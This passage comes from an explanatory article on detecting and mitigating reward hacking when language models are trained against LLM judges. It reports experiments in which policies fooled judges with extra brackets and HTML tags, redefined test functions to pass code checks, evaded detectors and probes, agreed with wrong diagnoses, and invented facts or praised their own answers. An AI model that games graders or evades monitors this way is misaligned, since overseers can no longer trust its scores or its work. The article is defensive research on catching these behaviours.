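The constant γ sets the size of the penalty. The idea is that a trick often depends on details, such as a particular arrangement of brackets, so a small change to the policy loses the reward, while a good answer can usually survive rewording. Training that avoids steep regions should therefore end up where the judge is more often right. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions, including that similar answers deserve similar rewards. To estimate the penalty, the method nudges the parameters along the gradient and measures how the gradient changes. In one of their setups, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

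The experiments used small Qwen2.5 policies and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without any safeguard, the smaller policy's judge score rose sharply, while its accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The policy was raising its score by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags, which misled the judge. The table shows final test accuracy.

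| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Training on the unprotected judge nearly destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularization prevented this and did clearly better than the KL penalty, but a plain rule did better still. The judge was tiny by current standards, and the larger policy seems to have had only one run per method.

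The method should help less with mistakes that a judge makes regardless of the details of the agent's output. If a judge overlooks uninvited emails however the agent words them, the reward stays high across all the wordings, so there is no steep region to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even encourage hacking in such a case, though they didn't see it happen.

### Acting on a hacking detector during training

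Another option is to keep the original reward and add a detector for reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with known loopholes, ten times per setup. In the coding environment, the task named the function that would test the program, so the policy could define its own version of that function and pass without solving the problem. The detector was either an LLM judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity.

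A simple penalty for flagged rollouts didn't stop most runs from learning to hack. Policies trained against the judge added explanations after the code in 29% of their hacks and printed lists of labelled test cases in 21%, compared with 5% for each without a detector. Both features were slightly more common in the hacks that the judge missed.

Even at 70% accuracy, artificial detectors that made random mistakes matched or beat real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. This supports the earlier point that errors a policy can learn to repeat do more damage than random ones.

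Wong and colleagues then compared ways of using the detector:

- Larger penalties stopped more hacking but gave the policy more reason to evade the detector. In the harshest version, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.
- With small or infrequent penalties, the policy hacked anyway and accepted the loss.
- Dropping flagged rollouts from training kept policies from changing their internal activity to evade the probe, but they still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. It brought no benefit with the judge.

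Replacing hard problems with easier ones also reduced hacking. Among runs that were neither detected nor penalised, the share that hacked fell from 100% to 60%, probably because honest answers earned rewards more often. Stronger judges helped too. They lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had looked about equally good beforehand.

In the other two environments, the team combined a stronger judge with easier problems and a lower threshold for flagging, which also means more false alarms. In medical chat, where the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking returned to the level of training without the loophole, without reducing performance. In biography writing, where the policy was rewarded for inventing facts, the improved judge stopped the hacking, while the basic one had no effect. They still conclude that nothing fully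 stopped hacking without affecting performance, which seems too pessimistic for medical chat but fits the coding results.

### Rehearsing with a planted flaw

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed grader unless something is added to prevent it. If they are right, a developer needs to notice when a judge's verdicts stop reflecting quality. The usual sign is that the training score keeps rising while the reference score falls. But outside experiments, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it's hard to tell whether a detection method works.

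Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the flaw themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the output has the planted feature

The features were certain words, a friendly tone, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following and health tasks. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the top-scoring outputs.

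Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

A developer who used only Arena-Hard as the reference test would have missed the damage from rewarding self-praise. On IFBench, a strict test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training on the instruction-following tasks without a planted flaw raised the score to 33.3, while training with the reward for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, which an LLM judge grades, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and above the 8.5 of the model trained without the flaw.

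Wang and colleagues also built RHDA, an agent that searches training logs for hacking. It is given the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total rewards, but not the ordinary judge's separate score. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The better version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. It cost about 5 cents a run. Monitors that examined sampled steps in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

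RHDA analyses logs after the fact, and the planted features leave obvious traces in the text. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. People can use the same search method, but they need to look at the middle of the run as well as the ends. In one trial, an agent that mostly compared the first and last checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) dated a shortcut to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

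A developer could test the planned measurements by planting a flaw in the reward. For the meeting agent, the developer might add a bonus for a harmless phrase, train a disposable copy of the policy, and check whether the measurements detect the change. If they miss this flaw, they will probably also miss flaws nobody has thought of.

### When the reference grader fails too

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth on tasks without answer keys. Wong and colleagues' results show that this can understate how much accuracy the training judge has lost. In the three runs they examined, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy at spotting hacks, while three judges from other developers, not used in training, lost 30% to 34%. Since all four had started at about the same accuracy, comparing the training judge with one of the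 others would have revealed only a fifth to a third of its real loss.

These figures have wide margins of error, and stronger reference judges might have done better. But Liu and colleagues' policies also fooled a judge that had no part in their training, so the problem isn't unique to this experiment. Adding judges to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes.

A reference is more trustworthy when it gets its information differently from the judge, as an answer key or code that reads the tool-call log does. People can be fooled too, but they may notice something that every judge missed. A developer can also mix tasks with known outcomes into those that only a judge can grade. If the judge starts accepting wrong answers on the tasks with known outcomes, its other verdicts are suspect. Correct verdicts on those tasks don't show that the others are reliable, because a policy may exploit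 the judge only where nothing else checks the work.

### What to measure, and when to stop

Before a run, the developer should sample the untrained policy, find the outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and estimate each trick's exposure (how often it would be rewarded). Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for this, about 5% as many responses as one training run produces. For an agent, the developer also needs the judge's detection rate for each type of over-action and its false alarm rate on authorised uses of each tool. Small samples can mislead because a judge that catches all 50 planted violations of one type could still miss about 6% of violations of that type.

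During the run, the training judge and the reference should regularly grade the same held-out tasks. Comparing how much each pass rate has risen since the start is more informative than comparing the rates themselves. For example, CUAJudge's pass rate started below the rules', so for a while its growing leniency would have looked like improving agreement. The developer should also track how often the judge accepts an output that the reference rejects, for each type of task and each known trick.

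Some warning signs need no second judge. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, the gradient grew as hacking began. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's explanations became much shorter, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the self-internalization gap stopped improving. Any of these signs is a reason to look more closely, but their absence doesn't show that a run is safe. People should read some of the highest-scoring outputs at fixed intervals even when every number looks good, because a trick that fools both judges raises both scores. Canary cases can also reveal leaked answers.

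Lyu and colleagues' definition of exploitation would make a reasonable rule for stopping training. Every 10 steps, they collected 200 outputs and measured the share that used a given trick, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the trick as exploited once this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. The second check matters most when the starting share is high. At 20%, chance alone would produce a 5-point rise in a single check about one time in ten.

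A developer could stop the run when any trick or type of over-action meets that condition, or when the reference score falls in two consecutive checks while the training score rises. One convincing example of a trick that gets top scores from both graders should be enough to pause the run, because the scores can no longer be relied on to reveal the trick.

After stopping, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the trick began to spread, which may be well before anyone noticed it. The policy at the latest checkpoint already uses the trick often, so if training continued from there, even a small remaining weakness in the repaired judge could bring the trick back. The developer also has to repeat the audit after each repair. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, policies exploited others, and measuring exposure beforehand correctly identified the next one in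 three of four runs.
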